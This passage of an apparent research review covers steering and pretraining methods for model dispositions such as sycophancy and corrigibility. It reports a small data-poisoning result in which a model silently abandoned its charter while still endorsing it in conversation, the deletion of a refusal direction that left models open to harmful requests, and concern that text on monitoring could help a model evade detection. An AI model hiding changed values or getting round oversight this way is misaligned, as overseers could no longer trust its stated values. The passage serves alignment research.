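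A small number of contrary training examples can also undo the effect. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%, although the model had been trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

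Kutasov and colleagues report that their gains lasted through reinforcement learning, while Baines and colleagues found only a weak effect after it. The difference may come from what the reinforcement learning rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that reward harmlessness, which supports the message of the documents. In the ship game, the rewarded choices fitted both motives, and the models drifted towards the profit motive.

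### Attaching the trait to the assistant

A model can also learn a trait from added text without showing it when acting as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests it had learned good conduct partly as a fact about the character Claude. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to solve this by introducing the assistant during pretraining. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents, written as the future assistant reflecting on the text in light of a constitution.

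In a 3-billion-parameter model, this lowered the rate of risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining. The improvement depended on post-training with answers in the same style as the comments. Without those answers, the model had learned the values but didn't apply them as an assistant.

The timing of the comments also mattered, since adding them only near the end of pretraining didn't improve choices in the dilemmas. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, adding documents only late in pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with 15.2% and 13.2% misaligned answers respectively after post-training. Those documents were about AIs facing choices like those in the test, while the comments were about ordinary web pages. A model may need longer to learn a disposition from scattered remarks than from direct examples.

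### Combining common traits

If sycophancy is a mixture of common traits, a researcher could steer it by combining the directions for those traits, without any examples of sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose building it from the six HEXACO factors and their 24 narrower subtraits. One combination adds flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts inquisitiveness, which should make a model agree warmly and ask few questions. Another adds social self-esteem and patience and subtracts modesty, which should produce more calculated flattery.

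So far the researchers have only compared the directions for sycophancy and the six factors. They extracted each direction from 200 pairs of examples in four small Llama and Qwen models, then calculated the cosines between sycophancy and the factors. Sycophancy was closest to Extraversion and had little or no overlap with Openness, Conscientiousness or Emotionality. They also planned to extract the subtrait directions, steer with the combinations and delete them from the activations, but the paper reports no results from these steps.

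The geometry doesn't fit the theory very well. Jain and colleagues describe sycophancy in one example as Agreeableness minus Conscientiousness, but it barely overlapped with Conscientiousness. Sycophancy also had a notable correlation with Honesty-Humility, which they attribute to modesty, though by their own definition people who score low on Honesty-Humility flatter others to get what they want. The overlap with Extraversion may reflect an enthusiastic style that the sycophantic and extraverted examples share.

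Cosines do show how much of a direction a combination could capture. If the trait directions $\tau_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and $c_i$ is the cosine between $\tau_i$ and the sycophancy direction $s$, the best combination and its cosine with $s$ are

$$\hat s = \sum_i c_i \tau_i, \qquad \cos(\hat s, s) = \sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

Suppose sycophancy has a cosine of 0.5 with Extraversion, 0.3 with Honesty-Humility and 0 with the rest. The best combination of these traits then has a cosine of 0.58 with sycophancy and accounts for 34% of the sycophancy vector's squared length. The other 66% could be noise or what distinguishes a sycophant from a sociable person.

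A combination of common traits may well leave out the part of a rare trait that matters. A mixture of agreeableness, humility and diligence might make a model defer to people and carry out their requests carefully, but corrigibility also requires it to tell a legitimate overseer from a stranger, which none of those three traits involves. Combining traits is therefore most promising when the rare trait is just an unusual mixture of common ones, and testing whether it is requires at least some examples of the trait itself.

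### Building the direction into the model

A developer can also give the model a direction for each concept instead of looking for one afterwards. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of writing strictly from left to right. They first had an automatic annotator label over a trillion tokens of training text with 33,732 concepts. Just before predicting a token, the model splits its activations into

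$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

where $K_i$ is a learned direction for labelled concept $i$ and $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model thinks the concept is present. The second sum does the same for concepts that the model discovers itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. To steer towards a concept, the researchers add its $K_i$ to the activations in earlier layers. They don't have to estimate this direction from examples, because the model already uses it to make predictions.

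They tested steering on 72 random concepts, with a judge model scoring both the presence of the concept and the quality of the text from 0 to 2:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, unsteered | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After pretraining, prompted | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Rare concepts often couldn't be steered even when they had their own direction. Madsen and colleagues report that steering after pretraining did not generalise to less frequent concepts, and that about a third of concepts never became active at any steering strength. For those concepts, $k_i$ stayed near zero even when the researchers added $K_i$.

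The researchers attribute the failures to the model never having encountered an added direction during pretraining. That was equally true of common concepts, so it can't by itself explain why rare ones did worse. Rare concepts probably also did worse because a rare label gives the model fewer chances to learn its direction and to recognise the concept. This is some of the most direct evidence that frequency affects steering, but it concerns label frequency in an unusual kind of model, and the researchers don't give a correlation between frequency and success.

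Their remedy was to include steering in further training. They labelled individual tokens, added the matching directions at those tokens, and rewarded the model for recognising the concept and for giving more probability to words associated with it. They report that adding one direction was then enough to activate the target concept. In a controlled comparison, including steering raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24 but the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14. Further training without steering accounted for most of the gain in the concept score, raising it from 1.07 after pretraining to 1.21. These scores are averages, so they don't show whether rare concepts became as steerable as common ones.

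Nearly all of the labels are for subject matter, with about 80 for tone and only eight for categories relevant to alignment. Rewarding associated words makes sense for a topic like astronomy, but it may not work for a disposition like corrigibility. The words most associated with corrigibility would probably include "oversight" and "shutdown", and a model could learn to write about oversight without becoming more willing to accept it. A built-in direction also still requires text, because someone has to name the trait and find examples of it before training starts.

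### Choosing better examples

Changing the examples is much cheaper than retraining a model, and it can fix directions that mostly represent a more common trait. In the earlier calculation, comparing answers that accept correction with answers that refuse it gave the direction $r + 3n$, which contains three times as much agreeableness ($n$) as corrigibility ($r$). Suppose a researcher instead collects friendly and curt versions of both kinds of answer, with these average activations:

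| | Friendly | Curt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correction | $r + 3n$ | $r$ |
| Resists correction | $3n$ | $0$ |

Subtracting the average of the bottom row from the average of the top row gives

$$\frac{(r + 3n) + r}{2} - \frac{3n + 0}{2} = r$$

so agreeableness cancels out. The friendly answers that resist correction do most of the work here. They are near misses, because they resemble the trait without having it. Other useful near misses would be a model that gives in to a stranger with no authority, or one that accepts a correction cheerfully and then doesn't carry it out.

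A researcher needs more examples after balancing them, because the direction's squared length falls from 10 to 1. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the same relative precision takes about ten times as many. The 150 pairs that Braun found sufficient for most behaviours would become 1,500. Adding examples without balancing them would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

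The choice of opposite also affects what a steering direction represents. A direction extracted by contrasting flattering answers with their obvious opposite, blunt disagreement, would mostly represent agreement. Steering against it might make a model contradict users who are right. A better comparison set would include answers that agree with a correct user without flattering them, and answers that disagree politely with a mistaken one.

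Finally, the researcher has to check that the direction moves the intended trait more than its neighbours. Athmaram and colleagues ran such a check on topics by asking whether steering raised a topic's own words more than those of other topics. Religion and money, which steered strongly, passed, while weaker topics were less specific. For traits, one could use the ratio

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{change in the target trait}}{\text{largest change in a neighbouring trait}}$$

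Bhandari and colleagues found that the target and the most affected other trait both moved by an average of 3.1 points in Llama, which gives a specificity of about 1. Some traits naturally go together, so a ratio near 1 isn't always a failure. But if a corrigibility direction raises agreeableness as much as corrigibility, the researcher should test it on cases where the two conflict, such as the stranger's request.

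Researchers should check the judge in the same way. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that small pushes towards evil in Gemma 3 1B mainly made loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad" more likely, yet the judge model counted these answers as evil. Asking it to rate sadness and coldness as separate traits would have exposed the problem. Researchers should also test several coefficients, because Fan and colleagues found that the range in which steering works varies a lot between concepts and between prompts. A test at a single coefficient would miss a side effect that appears at a slightly higher one.

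Better examples can't help if the model doesn't represent the trait at all. Billa tests for this by training a small neural network to read a concept from the activations at each layer, and argues that no steering method will work at a layer where the network fails. If such a network can distinguish friendly answers that accept correction from friendly answers that resist it, on examples it wasn't trained on, then changing the steering examples or the method is worthwhile. If it fails at every layer, adding text is probably the better option.

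### Control and propensity

For harmful traits, more text could improve control while making default behaviour worse. Suppose a model trained on little hostile text scores 30 out of 100 for hostility, and each unit of steering changes the score by 10 points. A model trained on more of it scores 40, but each unit changes its score by 20. At a coefficient of −1, both models score 20. At −1.5, the model with more hostile text is better, with a score of 10 compared with 15. The break-even point is

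$$|\alpha| = \frac{\text{increase in the unsteered score}}{\text{increase in the slope}} = \frac{40 - 30}{20 - 10} = 1$$

The steeper slope also helps someone who wants a more hostile model, since the scores at +1 are 60 and 40. If a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can't steer the activations directly, and the developer gets most of the benefit. If it publishes the weights, anyone can choose the coefficient, and users who don't steer get the worse default.

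That is one reason to filter such text out of the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing most text about AI also improved default behaviour. The researchers add that some discussions could teach a model how people monitor its reasoning, which could help it avoid detection. Such text supplies knowledge as well as examples of a disposition, and filtering has worked better on knowledge than on dispositions.

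A clearer representation might also be easier to attack. Minder and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from their models' activations, which made all of them vulnerable to harmful requests. The models trained with the assistant's comments lost the most protection. The researchers suggest that better alignment may give a model a clearer representation of harm, which an attacker can then find and remove. But the models trained with comments also had more protection to begin with. After the deletion, the models that had seen the comments from the start still made better choices in the dilemmas.

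The main argument for including the text is that a model may need to learn what bad behaviour looks like to avoid it. Li and colleagues found some support for this, as moderate amounts of toxic text made toxicity easier to suppress. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model with extra text about misaligned AIs was less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest the same explanation, though they didn't examine the models' activations. Timing also matters, since misaligned text added late in training could make the finished assistant worse.

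Filtering also risks removing useful examples. Many of the good documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe an AI that considers misbehaving and decides against it, and a filter for misbehaviour might delete them. Adding these documents worked about equally well with and without filtering, so filtering seems to add little once they are included. In a smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues kept the assistant's comments on harmful documents but stopped the model from learning to predict the documents, and most of the improvement in following the constitution disappeared.

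It therefore seems better to include harmful behaviour with a response to it, such as a character's reasons for refusing or a comment on what went wrong, and to filter out practical instructions. A developer could also try to keep the two apart inside the model. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to confine knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to modules that can be switched off. A disposition may be harder to confine, because a model can be deceitful about any subject.
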